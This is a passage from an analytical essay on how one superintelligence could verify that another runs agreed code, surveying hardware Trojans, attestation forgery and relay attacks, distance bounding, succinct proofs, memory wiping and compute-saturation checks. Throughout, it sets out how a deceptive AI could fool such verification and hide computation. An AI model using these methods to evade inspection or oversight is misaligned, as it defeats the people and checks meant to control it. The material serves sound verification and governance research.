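Chips also depart from their designs by accident. In 2014, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Intel found that reading one row of a memory chip many times in quick succession could flip bits in neighbouring rows. The effect, called Rowhammer, appeared in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. Proofs about software normally assume that reading one memory location does not change any other.

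Steve Omohundro, a researcher who wants to extend formal proof to physical systems, says in the comments on *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) that memory becomes more vulnerable to Rowhammer as it gets denser, and that attackers have found ways around the fixes so far. He thinks a full solution will probably need a formal model of the chip's electromagnetic and material physics.

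Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large neural networks, have the same weakness. In 2025 a University of Toronto team flipped eight bits in the memory of an Nvidia A6000. A single flip in the right place reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. Error-correcting memory can repair single flips like these, but it slows the GPU somewhat.

A could exploit such a weakness even if S were a few hundred lines of verified code. A could choose a standard, Trojan-free memory chip with a known weak spot and arrange for S's normal operation to disturb the row that holds the region's boundary.

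Processors can also give wrong results without warning, which engineers call silent data errors. In 2021 Meta engineers traced some missing files to a processor core that gave 0 for 1.1 to the power of 53, when the answer is about 156. Google engineers reported the same year that they were finding a few faulty cores per several thousand machines. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, it attributed 6 of 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days to silent data errors, a count that includes only the errors somebody noticed.

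Redundancy deals with most accidental faults. A's machine could run three processors and act on the majority answer. If each processor gives a wrong answer one time in a thousand, independently, two or more will be wrong only about three times in a million. This wouldn't stop a dishonest A that had put the same Trojan in two of the three. Accidental faults also make B's evidence less conclusive. If B catches A's machine disobeying S once, A can blame a bad core, and may be telling the truth.

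### Looking at the silicon

B could also take a chip apart to inspect it. The usual method is to strip off the layers one at a time, photograph each with an electron microscope that can resolve details of a few nanometres, and compare the pictures with the design files. In 2023 a German team that included Endres Puschner and Becker tested this method. One group introduced 40 small differences between four chips and their design files, and a second group found 37 of them. The three it missed were all on the chip with the smallest features, made with a 28-nanometre process. The second group also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small blocks from which designers assemble a chip.

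A detection rate of 92.5% would deter A with the usual payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but B needs 98% if the region is worth 100 to a successful cheat. The real rate might be lower, because A would pick the change that is hardest to see, and the best current chips have much finer features than a 28-nanometre chip. Ordinary electron images also don't show dopants clearly, though a Japanese team reported in 2014 that a suitable microscope technique can reveal changes like Becker's.

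This inspection destroys the chip, so B has to infer that the chips in A's probes are the same as the one it inspected. The inference is easier if B picked that one at random from A's batch.

X-rays can show a chip's internal structure without stripping its layers. In 2024 a team at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland resolved details of about 4 nanometres in a commercial chip. But the method needs a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays, and the sharpest images so far come from samples a few micrometres wide cut from the chip.

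Infrared inspection leaves the chip working. Silicon is transparent to infrared light with a wavelength above roughly one micrometre, so a camera can photograph a chip's circuitry through its back while it is on a circuit board, provided the packaging leaves the silicon exposed. The hardware designer Andrew Huang demonstrated this in 2023 with fairly cheap equipment. But the wavelength limits the detail to around one micrometre, and one square micrometre of a leading-edge chip can hold about 100 transistors. An inspector could check that the large blocks are the right size and in the right place but would miss a change as small as A2.

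B might therefore ask A to use an old-fashioned chip with features large enough to see. Such a chip would be fast enough if S is short. Enthusiasts have photographed the 6502, a 1975 processor with about 3,500 transistors, and reconstructed its circuit from the pictures. But A could hide a much finer circuit in the empty space on a coarse chip, so B has to search at the scale of the smallest thing A can build, even if everything in the official design is a thousand times larger.

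### Hardware that comes with a proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want to build hardware that can't misbehave. They define provably compliant hardware as physical hardware whose operation is governed by a provable contract. Like Ciliberto and colleagues' Airlock, such a contract checks each action before allowing it, but relies on secure hardware to do so. Breaking the contract would be "provably physically impossible", so compliance wouldn't depend on the threat of legal punishment.

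This moves the difficulty to the secure hardware that does the checking. Tegmark and Omohundro say that existing devices fall short of what they have in mind, and they list the missing pieces as research problems. The hardware would need sensors for temperature, radiation, pressure and other signs of tampering, and it would erase its secret keys if they detected an attack. Ideally, a proof would show that the sensors detect every physically possible attack. The designers would also have to bound the error that comes from treating a physical device as a computation.

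Tegmark and Omohundro support their goal of provable safety with Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that if a statement is true in every model of a set of axioms, it has a proof from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may find. This is reasonable for a formal description of a device, but the description may not match the device. The analog hardware attack A2 can violate a property that has a valid proof from axioms describing a chip as zeros and ones. A property can also lack a proof because the axioms leave too much open, even though the actual chip is safe.

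The natural response is to include more physics in the axioms. In the comments on *Provably Safe AI*, Omohundro says that the most secure infrastructure should have proofs that hold against any agent that obeys the laws of physics. But he accepts that an adversary may be able to break a model's assumptions by using a deeper level of physics. For example, mechanical engineers have good models of how steel beams bend, but those models can be wrong if someone has tampered with the beams' manufacture. He concludes that the formal models must also cover weaknesses in the assumptions of higher-level models.

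It isn't clear how much physical detail a model would need to include. Chip designers leave most electrical effects out of the digital model because a model containing all of them would be too complicated to prove much about. Proofs about physical quantities often work with ranges that are certain to contain the true value, and these can quickly become too wide to be useful. Omohundro gives the example of x − x, where x lies between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but the simplest method treats the two x's as unrelated and gives a range from −1 to 1. Better methods keep track of how quantities are related. A commenter replied that doing this for a large neural network would take an enormous amount of computation, and that in practice people have to assume rounding errors are random. Chen and colleagues' attack, which amplified rounding differences, shows that this assumption can fail.

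Goldhaber and Omohundro suggest a mechanical lock that provably nobody can pick as an early test of the approach. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who doubts that it will happen, bet $10,000 against a supporter's $1,000. To stay in the bet, the supporter needs a formally verified design and at least three matching locks by the end of 2026, after which experts would have until the end of 2027 to pick one. The supporter later put his chances below 10% because no relevant project had started, which doesn't show that such a lock is impossible. The theorem would also be hard to state. In the discussion, one commenter asked whether a key-shaped device with adjustable cuts and pressure sensors would count as a pick. Omohundro proposed separating the part that senses the key from the part that checks it, so that nothing within the attacker's reach reveals the correct pattern.

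A more basic problem for B is that tamper sensors are meant to protect a device from outsiders, but here the suspect is the owner, who may also have built the sensors. Even when someone else makes the device, its owner can attack it at leisure, as researchers have done with Intel's SGX, one of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples of existing secure hardware.

### Inspecting every atom

A superintelligent B might be able to map every atom in A's chip. The top ten micrometres of one square centimetre of silicon contain about 5 × 10^19 atoms. An instrument that located a billion atoms a second would need about 1,600 years, although B could use many instruments at once. Atom probe tomography can already identify individual atoms, but it pulls them off a tiny needle-shaped sample and misses many of them.

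A complete map would show the atoms that make up a dopant Trojan or A2. It would also reduce the worry about deeper levels of physics, because the behaviour of electrons and nuclei at ordinary temperatures is very well tested. A would probably need to know quite new physics to hide a mechanism from an inspector who knew where every atom was.

But B would still have to work out what the chip does. Simulating that many atoms is far harder than simulating a circuit, so B would group them into transistors and wires, which means using a simplified model again. B could at least require the design to account for everything on the map, so it wouldn't need to know in advance what a Trojan looks like. But no two untampered chips are identical atom for atom, since dopants, for example, land partly at random. B would have to decide which differences are harmless, and A could try to hide a Trojan among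 them. The atoms' positions also don't reveal everything stored in the chip's memory. Flash memory stores data as trapped electrons, which B would have to measure separately without disturbing them.

The map would come from B's instrument, which contains processors of its own, so the same problem arises there. B is in a much better position to deal with it, because, as with compilers, B can use an instrument that it built before it met A and check it against a second one that works differently. B loses this advantage if it is the less capable party and has to borrow A's instrument.

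B also needs to examine the chip that will actually steer the probes, without breaking it. If A is light years away, B has to send the instrument there. A's machines would then surround it, and B would have to decide whether to believe the reports it sent back.

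## Remote attestation, or proving at a distance what a machine is running

B would not need to send an instrument if A's chips could report which software they are running in a form that A can't fake. An ordinary message wouldn't work, because any program can send the words "I am S". Engineers facing the same problem on Earth use remote attestation, in which a machine's hardware sends a distant party a signed report listing the software the machine loaded. A small protected part of the chip produces the report, and other software on the machine isn't supposed to be able to alter it.

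### One exchange between B and A's machine

The method combines digital signatures with a cryptographic hash function. A hash function H turns a file of any length into a short number called a hash, typically 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

Suppose A's machine runs some start-up code, an operating system and S. The exchange goes like this:

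1. At the factory, the manufacturer fixes a secret number in the chip. The chip derives a signing key from it, and the manufacturer signs a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to one of its chips.
2. When A's machine starts, the chip hashes each piece of software before running it and combines the result with the previous hash: h₁ = H(start-up code), h₂ = H(h₁, operating system), h₃ = H(h₂, S).
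3. B picks a random 256-bit number, r, and sends it to A's machine.
4. The chip signs r and h₃ together and sends B the signed report with the certificate.
5. B checks both signatures, checks that r is the number it sent, and compares h₃ with the value it has calculated for itself.

The secret number and the circuits that use it are the root of trust, which B has to rely on without testing. *TEE Anchor* (2026) gives the standard names for the other roles. A's machine is the attester, B is the relying party, and whoever checks the report, who may also be B, is the verifier.

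The chain of hashes prevents A from loading a spy program early and then leaving it out of the record, because each hash depends on everything loaded before it. The random number prevents A from replaying a report that it saved while the machine was running the right software. B can calculate the correct h₃ only because it has rebuilt S bit for bit. B must do the same for the start-up code and the operating system, because it learns nothing from the hash of a program it has never examined.

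According to *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026), real reports also include the platform's identity, configuration and security version. Cloud companies usually attest a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others. On AMD's processors, the report ties a hash of the virtual machine's initial contents to AMD's chain of certificates, according to *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026).

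If all the checks succeed, and assuming A can't forge signatures, B knows that a holder of the key signed r and h₃ after B chose r. A large quantum computer could forge many of the kinds of signature in use today. B wants the much stronger conclusion that S is steering A's probes. For that, B also has to assume that the software hasn't changed since the chip hashed it, that only the chip can use the key, that the chip signs only true hashes with it, that the manufacturer is honest, and that the chip is in the right machine.

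### Changes after the measurement

The random number shows that the signature is new, but the hashes were computed when the machine last started. If A overwrote S's instructions while S was running, h₃ would stay the same. A proof of memory safety can rule out bugs in S that would allow this, but A may still be able to interfere from a layer below S.

Most of the evidence about this comes from trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that isolate a program from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Customers who use them are in a position like B's, because they run programs on distant computers whose owners they don't want to trust.

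The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) describes one such attack by researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany. Someone who controlled the host computer could shift a protected program's stack pointer, the number the program uses to find its working data and the instruction to return to. The attacker could then redirect the program or run other code inside the protected machine without changing the initial contents described in the attestation report. AMD rated the flaw medium severity and released microcode updates for it in July and October 2025.

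In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) switched another user's running virtual machine into debug mode on an Intel server, which let the host copy the virtual machine's memory in readable form. They then restored the original data, and the virtual machine kept running with its attestation status unchanged.

B could ask for frequent restarts, each followed by a new report, to limit how long a change could last. A could also keep S in memory that nobody can rewrite without opening the case. But if A is ten light years away, every report is at least ten years old when B reads it, and A's probes might already have arrived by the time B learns of a change.

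### Stolen keys and false measurements

Anyone who extracts a chip's signing key can use any machine to sign any hash. In the autumn of 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks that suggested this, or something equally damaging, could be done cheaply. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory.

The WireTap attack extracted an Intel SGX attestation key. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* puts the cost of the interposer below $1,000. TEE.fail then achieved a similar result on newer servers, also for under $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they extracted keys from machines with Intel's fully trusted, up-to-date status and could then sign any SGX or TDX report. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from a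 different computer as their own, and ran AI workloads without the protection described in the reports. On AMD's servers they extracted keys from encryption software inside a protected virtual machine, which is serious but less direct than taking AMD's attestation key.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the root secret behind the attestation key from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors. AMD uses a separate signing key for each version of the chip's firmware so that a report can show the machine has the latest fixes. Anyone with the root secret can derive those keys, so the version number in a report from one of these chips is now weak evidence of which firmware it is running.

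An attacker can also get a chip to sign something false without extracting its key. De Meulemeester and colleagues did this on Intel TDX with parts costing $159, not counting labour and development. Their interposer makes the memory keep old data after the processor tries to write new data. They replaced the recorded hash of their own virtual machine with the hash of a legitimate one, and Intel's software produced a valid report for it. A machine with a backdoor would therefore pass the check as the trusted one. Battering RAM, a 2025 attack, used a module that KU Leuven priced at less than 50 euros. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, explains that the attack could get a backdoored AMD virtual machine attested as genuine.

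An attacker can forge AMD's reports without physical access to the server. Fabricked, a 2026 attack covered by Tom's Hardware, did so every time by exploiting how AMD's processors route data between their parts during startup. In September, XCA's *Mior* (2026) described another attack on the same routing that also let a malicious host forge valid reports.

The manufacturers have mostly treated these two kinds of attack differently. AMD released updates for StackWarp and Fabricked, which need only control of the software. Intel said that two interposer attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, were outside the protection its memory encryption offers and that it didn't plan to list them in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It said relying parties "should understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting", and added that a stronger mode on newer processors gives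 additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD intended to issue mitigations for another interposer attack, TEE.fail. According to its article *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, both companies also consider DDRop outside their threat models.

Intel's position is defensible for a server in a guarded data centre. Chuang and colleagues describe two responses based on location. One is to check that a machine is in such a place, and the other is to accept reports only from a list of processors known to be there. *TEE Anchor* similarly proposes that organisations endorse machines. But A keeps its machines in its own territory, and B has no independent organisation to vouch for them. If these chips were the best available, attestation would raise the cost of a successful lie from nothing to perhaps a few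 thousand dollars, and the region is surely worth more than that.

Some of the weakness comes from a compromise that A and B wouldn't have to make. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers protected memory more strongly, but only up to 512 megabytes, and that the server version gave up some of this protection to cover a terabyte. If S is a few hundred lines long, it would fit easily into the smaller space, or into memory on the processor itself, where no interposer could reach it. This would stop the cheapest attacks, but the older design had serious flaws, and in 2018 a software attack called Foreshadow extracted its attestation keys.

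### A manufacturer that both sides trust

Even if nobody can open the chip, B still relies on the manufacturer's certificate. The manufacturer could generate a key outside any chip, certify it as genuine and give it to A. A could then sign any report in software, and the key's certificate would look like all the others.

Governments already worry about a mild version of this problem. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* notes that Europe hopes to use these systems for cloud services under its own control, but that users still have to trust the hardware manufacturer. Researchers and regulators, including Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, question whether this would make the services truly independent. European governments at least buy from companies that can lose customers and be held to account in court. Two superintelligences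 that developed around different stars have no common supplier, so A would have to sign its own certificate, which would add nothing to A's promise.

B could make the attestation chip and send it to A, so that B would know the key had started out secret. But A might fear that the chip contained a hardware Trojan and want to open it. Opening a chip would also let A look for a way to extract the key, with no time limit. A could agree to examine some chips from a batch and install others that B picked, but B would still need to know that A had not tampered with the installed ones.

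### An honest machine answering for a dishonest one

A can deceive B without breaking any chip or bribing any manufacturer. It can run S forever on one untampered computer in a warehouse, forward each of B's challenges to that computer, and send B the replies. Every signature would be genuine and every hash correct, even though A's probes would be running a different program.

Bryan Parno described this kind of relay attack in *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Computer* (2008) and called it the cuckoo attack, after the bird that lays its eggs in other birds' nests. In Parno's example, a person wants to know whether the computer on their desk is clean. Malicious software on that computer forwards the challenge to a machine the attacker owns, which has a genuine security chip and clean software. The certificate confirms that the chip is genuine but doesn't show which computer it is in.

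Parno considered several remedies. The manufacturer could print a fingerprint of the chip's public key on the case for the owner to compare with the one in the report, or the chip could have its own connector that bypasses the computer's software. Both work reasonably well against a distant hacker, who can't reach the label or the connector, but not against A, which owns the case and can print whatever label it likes.

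Cloud services have a similar problem. A customer needs to know that its data is going to the machine that produced the report, so designers try to bind the report to the encrypted connection. SC Media reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of doing this and found that, with all of them, a customer could verify a legitimate server but encrypt its data for a malicious one. The problem affects products including Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp.

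A perfect fix would help WhatsApp's users much more than it would help B. The users want to know who can read their messages, so they only need to be certain that they are talking to the right program. B could be certain that it was talking to S, with nobody else listening, and still learn nothing about A's engines.

### Timing the reply

A relay takes time, because no signal travels faster than light. In *Distance-Bounding Protocols* (1993), Stefan Brands and David Chaum used this speed limit to calculate a responder's maximum distance. If a reply arrives a time t after the challenge, the responder is at most ct/2 away, where c is the speed of light. Light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a reply within one microsecond places the responder within 150 metres.

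The difficulty is that computing a reply also takes time. If B allows a millisecond for that, and A has a faster chip that needs almost none of it, A can use the millisecond to relay the challenge to a machine 150 kilometres away. A small security chip may take a tenth of a second to compute a signature, which would allow 15,000 kilometres, enough to reach most of the Earth's surface. Brands and Chaum therefore timed something much simpler than a signature:

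1. The chip picks a list of secret random bits and sends B a commitment, which fixes the bits without revealing them.
2. B sends one random bit. If the chip's next secret bit is 0, it immediately returns B's bit unchanged, and if the secret bit is 1 it returns the opposite.
3. They repeat this for each secret bit, and B times every reply.
4. The chip reveals its secret bits and signs a record of the whole exchange.

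A machine that is too far away has to reply before it receives B's bit, so each reply has only an even chance of being right. Over 20 rounds, its chance of getting every reply right is about one in a million.

This still depends on a trusted key, because the signature at the end identifies the responder. If A controls the key, it can give the secret bits to an accomplice close to B, let the accomplice answer quickly, and sign the record later. The test also sets only a maximum distance between the responder and the timer. If B times the exchange from ten light years away, it learns only that the responder is within ten light years, so the responder could be in any warehouse A owns within that distance. To learn more, B would have to put a timer next to A's machine, where A could tamper with it.

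Using several timers in different places doesn't solve the general problem. In 2009, Nishanth Chandran and colleagues proved that a group of cooperating devices, none of them at the claimed position, can imitate a device that is there. Later work extended this result to quantum messages, although the known general attacks need an enormous amount of shared entanglement. Even a timer accurate to a nanosecond, which measures distance to within 15 centimetres, wouldn't rule out two computers side by side in the same probe, one running S and the other connected to the engines.

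Timing can also replace the secret key, at least in principle. In software-based attestation, which Arvind Seshadri and colleagues developed in the mid-2000s, B sends a random number, and A's machine uses it to choose the order in which to read its own memory. The machine combines the values into a checksum, which B compares with the one it calculates from its own copy of what the memory should contain. The checking routine also reads its own code.

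A cheating machine could keep a clean copy of S in spare memory and read that instead. But it would have to test every address to decide whether to redirect it. If each step normally takes 20 clock cycles and the test adds two, the reply will take 10% longer. The designers make the routine as fast as they can, so that a cheat can't make up the time elsewhere, and have it repeat the steps enough times for the delay to be measurable.

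B has to know exactly how fast A's processor is, because a chip that is 10% faster would hide the delay completely. B also has to know that the machine isn't getting help from a better one. These assumptions are reasonable for a cheap sensor that B bought and placed on a table by itself, but poor for a processor that A designed and operates. Even on small devices, Claude Castelluccia and colleagues found ways to cheat several schemes in 2009.

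### Proofs that an output came from a program

The most promising way to avoid trusting A's hardware is to check the result instead. With a succinct proof of computation, A sends B an output and a short proof that running S on a given input produces that output. B can check the proof much faster than it could run S.

To see how this can work, suppose S runs for T steps. A writes out a table with one row for each step, showing what is in each of the processor's registers. For each column, A finds a polynomial that gives the entry in row 1 when x = 1, the entry in row 2 when x = 2, and so on. The rules of the processor say how each row must follow from the one before, and A can turn them into a single polynomial, C(x), that equals zero at every row where the rules hold. If they hold everywhere, C can be divided exactly by

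Z(x) = (x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − T),

so there is a polynomial Q for which C(x) = Z(x)Q(x). If even one step is wrong, there is no such Q.

B can check this without reading the whole table. A commits to its polynomials, B picks a random value of x, and A reveals what the polynomials equal there. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If S runs for a million steps, d might be about two million, or 2²¹. With arithmetic on 2¹²⁸ possible values, the chance that a false proof passes at a random point is at most 2²¹/2¹²⁸, or about 6 × 10⁻³³. Further checks confirm that A committed to polynomials of limited degree and started with the right program and input. A hash of the commitment can replace B's random choice, so A can send the proof in one message, which is a great advantage when A and B are ten light years apart.

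The proof holds whatever machine produced it. A's chips could contain Trojans, its compiler could have Thompson's backdoor, and the certificate could be a forgery, but a false proof would still fail verification. A proof can also conceal A's private inputs, so A could show that a network it had committed to earlier made a particular decision without revealing the network's weights. B must still assume that A can't break the cryptography, such as by finding two files with the same hash.

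Producing a proof is far slower than running the program. In 2024, Haochen Sun and colleagues reported a proof for one pass through a language model with 13 billion weights, which took just under 15 minutes to produce and was smaller than 200 kilobytes. This is probably too slow for most AI services, but a few hundred lines of steering code would take much less work to prove, and A has years between decisions.

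A succinct proof would give B nearly everything it could want to know about a computation, but it wouldn't connect the computation to a probe. Suppose S outputs an instruction for a probe to turn away from the region. A can send B a valid proof of that output and then steer the probe with a different program. Or A can give S a false position, and the proof will correctly show what S outputs for that position. Attestation is at least meant to establish something about one particular machine, whereas a mathematical proof is equally valid wherever it was computed, so A can relay one from another machine without breaking any rule of the scheme.

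A could try to close the gap with engines that, much like Ciliberto and colleagues' Airlock, act only on a command with a valid proof. B would then have to trust a small proof-checking circuit, the sensors and the wiring instead of a whole computer. That would be an improvement, but B would still have to inspect those parts physically.

### Attestation in AI services and agreements

AI companies already use remote attestation where the stakes are lower. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk dates Nvidia's first GPU with these protections, the H100, to 2023, and says Microsoft, Google and Amazon were all promoting confidential computing for AI by 2024. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced that year, runs AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple publishes the software its servers run, and a phone sends its request only to a server that can attest to running a published version.

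These services mainly use attestation to reassure customers that the company running the model can't read their data. The protection seems to work fairly well against a curious employee or a hacker who gets into the software, provided the fixes keep up with the attacks. A company that read the data would also risk its reputation and lawsuits from customers. Someone cheating with an interposer would need access to the building, though perhaps not for long. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a news account that describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack.

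States are closer to the position of A and B. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues ask how countries could check each other's compliance with agreements about AI. They think countries can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. One scheme would put special-purpose verification hardware in each country's data centres and use a separate data centre, verified by both sides, to examine sensitive computations without revealing secrets.

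In one simple version, the hardware would record a hash of every job, and the shared data centre would re-run a random sample. If 1% of jobs broke the rules, a sample of 300 would include at least one violation about 95% of the time. This could be enough for an agreement about training large AI models, where a violation might involve many jobs over several months. But a sample of that size would almost certainly miss a single forbidden job among a billion, and A needs to send its probes into the region only once.

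Harack and colleagues are much less hopeful about mobile devices that use AI, especially weapons. They rate the prospects for verifying rules about AI-enabled weapons as very limited today and still limited after five years of work, partly because states don't want others to examine their weapons. A's probes are also mobile and would be useful in a war, and A has at least as much reason as a state does to keep their workings secret.

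## Computation hidden elsewhere

Suppose B has solved every problem so far. It has examined A's machine with its own instruments and knows that the machine runs S and will keep running it. B has then established four of its five claims, but not the fifth, which is that nothing else under A's control acts against the agreement.

A only has to show B one machine to show that S is running. It can log everything the machine does and let B re-run parts of the log, or it can send succinct proofs. But even a perfect log of that machine contains no information about any other computer, so to show that nothing else is running, A would have to show B everything it owns and also show that the list was complete.

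Hidden computation is computing that an agent controls and has not disclosed to the inspector. A might have a copy of its own mind that S doesn't restrain, a weapon with a timer, or a probe launched before B arrived. If A agrees to be inspected in a year and launches a probe today at a tenth of the speed of light, the probe will be about 6,000 times as far away as the Earth is from the Sun when B starts work. The probe will then break the agreement even though the machine that B inspects keeps it.

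### Filling the memory

B might begin with a narrower question, which is whether A's known machine has room for anything besides S. Perito and Tsudik (2010), in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, describe a way to find out. They had in mind small devices, such as wireless sensors, that might contain malicious software. With B as the inspector, their simplest version goes like this:

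1. B sends the device as many random bits as its memory can hold.
2. The device writes them into its memory, over whatever was there.
3. The device sends the bits back, and B checks them.
4. B sends the program that the device is supposed to run.

B doesn't need to understand the old contents, so Rice's theorem is no obstacle. A malicious program doesn't survive, even if nobody could have recognised it.

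Suppose the memory holds n bits and A wants to keep c of them. That leaves n − c bits for recording B's random string. Those bits can be in 2^(n−c) different states, and each state leads to one answer. B's string is equally likely to be any of 2^n strings, so the device answers correctly with probability at most

2^(n−c) / 2^n = 2^(−c).

Perito and Tsudik argue only that random data can't be compressed. By this calculation, keeping ten bits works about one time in 1,000, and keeping 100 bits works about one time in 10³⁰.

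Returning all the data is slow, so the device can instead reply with a short code calculated from the data. An ordinary hash would be unsafe, because the device could calculate it as the bits arrived, without storing them. The paper's version uses the last bits to arrive as the key for the calculation, so the device can't start until it has received everything. A quicker option checks only a random selection of memory blocks. On a sensor with 5,120 blocks, if malicious code occupies 51 of them and the check covers 512, the paper's formula gives a 99.4% chance of catching it (the paper prints 99.94%). By the same formula, code that fitted into a single 128-byte block would escape about nine times in ten.

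The original method also assumes that the device gets no outside help, since it could otherwise send the random data to a second machine in another relay attack. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) replaces this assumption with a timing test like Brands and Chaum's, in which the verifier asks for randomly chosen blocks of memory. But the guarantee no longer covers the whole memory. In an example from *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025), the verifier asks a device with 8 kilobytes of memory 71 timed questions and can then be sure that 90% of the memory was erased, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a successful cheat. The remaining 800 bytes or so could hold one of the tiny seed programs from which programmers bootstrap a whole operating system.

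Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes an attempt to apply the method to AI hardware. Sending random data to a full rack of servers would take two or three hours, so the machine generates the data itself from a short seed, with each number depending on earlier ones. A cheat could discard some numbers and recalculate them when asked. To prevent this, the verifier asks only for numbers that take at least 65,536 hashes to rebuild and allows one millisecond for an answer, enough time for the test processor to compute about 40,900 hashes. Amodo Design estimates that wiping one tray of a current Nvidia server would take 43 minutes without its disks and about 24 hours with them. The wipe has to cover everything at once, because a cheat could otherwise move data from a disk that had not yet been wiped to one that had.

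The engineers hope to leave less than one gibibyte unwiped, for drivers and a minimal operating system. That is a very small part of an AI server's memory, but it is enough to hold tens of thousands of programs the size of S. As with software-based attestation, B also has to know the processor's speed. A processor about 60% faster than B believed would defeat the timing check.

Every version depends on B knowing n. If A's device holds n + c bits and B believes that it holds n, A can store the whole random string and is certain to answer every question correctly while keeping its c bits. Perito and Tsudik assume that the attacker can't modify the hardware, and they note that software checks of this kind are impossible in general against an attacker who can. Their assumption is reasonable for a virus in a sensor, but not for A, because A built the machine.

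### Using up the processor

B could also try to leave A's processor no time for anything else. Suppose the machine has a capacity of 100 units and S needs 60. B supplies another 40 units of work that is hard to do but easy to check. If A keeps up with both, the machine has no capacity left for other computation.

Hash puzzles are suitable work. B sends a random number and asks for a second number such that the hash of the two together begins with 40 zeros. Finding one takes about a trillion attempts on average, and checking it takes one. The number of attempts varies by chance, so B has to count many puzzles. If A should solve about 10,000 a day, the daily total will typically vary by about 100. If A diverted five of the 40 units, it would solve about 1,250 fewer puzzles a day, and B would certainly notice. If it diverted half a unit, it would solve about 125 fewer, which could be bad luck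 on any one day but not if the shortfall persisted for months.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes similar tests for AI chips. One borrows from hash puzzles to measure how much work a chip does in parallel. A second uses a long chain of steps that the chip must do in order, so extra processors don't help. The others measure how fast the chip multiplies matrices, which is most of what AI chips do, and whether data is in the chip's own memory or somewhere slower. None requires trusted firmware or the manufacturer's counters. The tests give statistical evidence of how busy a chip is, but they don't prove that it is doing nothing else.

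If the true capacity is 105, A can run S, do all of B's work and still have five units free. A gets the same result if it finds a way to run S with 55 units or solve the puzzles with 35, or if it sends some puzzles to a machine B doesn't know about. B would therefore have to know both the hardware and the best method A could use.

Even a small error in the total could leave too much computation unaccounted for. The computer that guided the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon executed fewer than 100,000 instructions a second, while a modern AI chip does about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Very roughly, steering a probe could take a ten-billionth of one chip's capacity. Saturation might stop A from secretly training a large neural network on the inspected machine, but it can't rule out a small program that waits for the right moment and sends one command.

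It would also require A to use energy solving useless puzzles and keep no spare capacity for emergencies. A might accept this for a few hours during a negotiation, but would probably accept it for centuries only if B were powerful enough to insist.

### Searching one planet

Both methods need a total that B can't get from the machine itself. Governments face the same problem with AI agreements, and many technical proposals don't address it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), for example, describes how to collect evidence of what declared clusters of AI chips are doing, but leaves undeclared clusters entirely out of scope.

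There is a good case that a search on Earth would find most of the hardware used for AI. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that large-scale AI development needs a lot of physical equipment, often in big data centres, and that this equipment is easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Ownership is also concentrated, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. Google alone has roughly a quarter, equivalent to about five million Nvidia H100 chips.

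Public information isn't enough, however. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled over 500 systems from public data and estimated that these were only 10–20% of those in existence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose adding chip makers' sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence work, monitoring of electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Their agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of peak speed would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

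The most detailed recent plan is Plan A in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which recommends a verified agreement between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), which summarises an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, reports the claim that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* cites the plan's supplement on covert projects for a slightly different estimate, that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, most of them in sites the size of small cities and the others through sales records.

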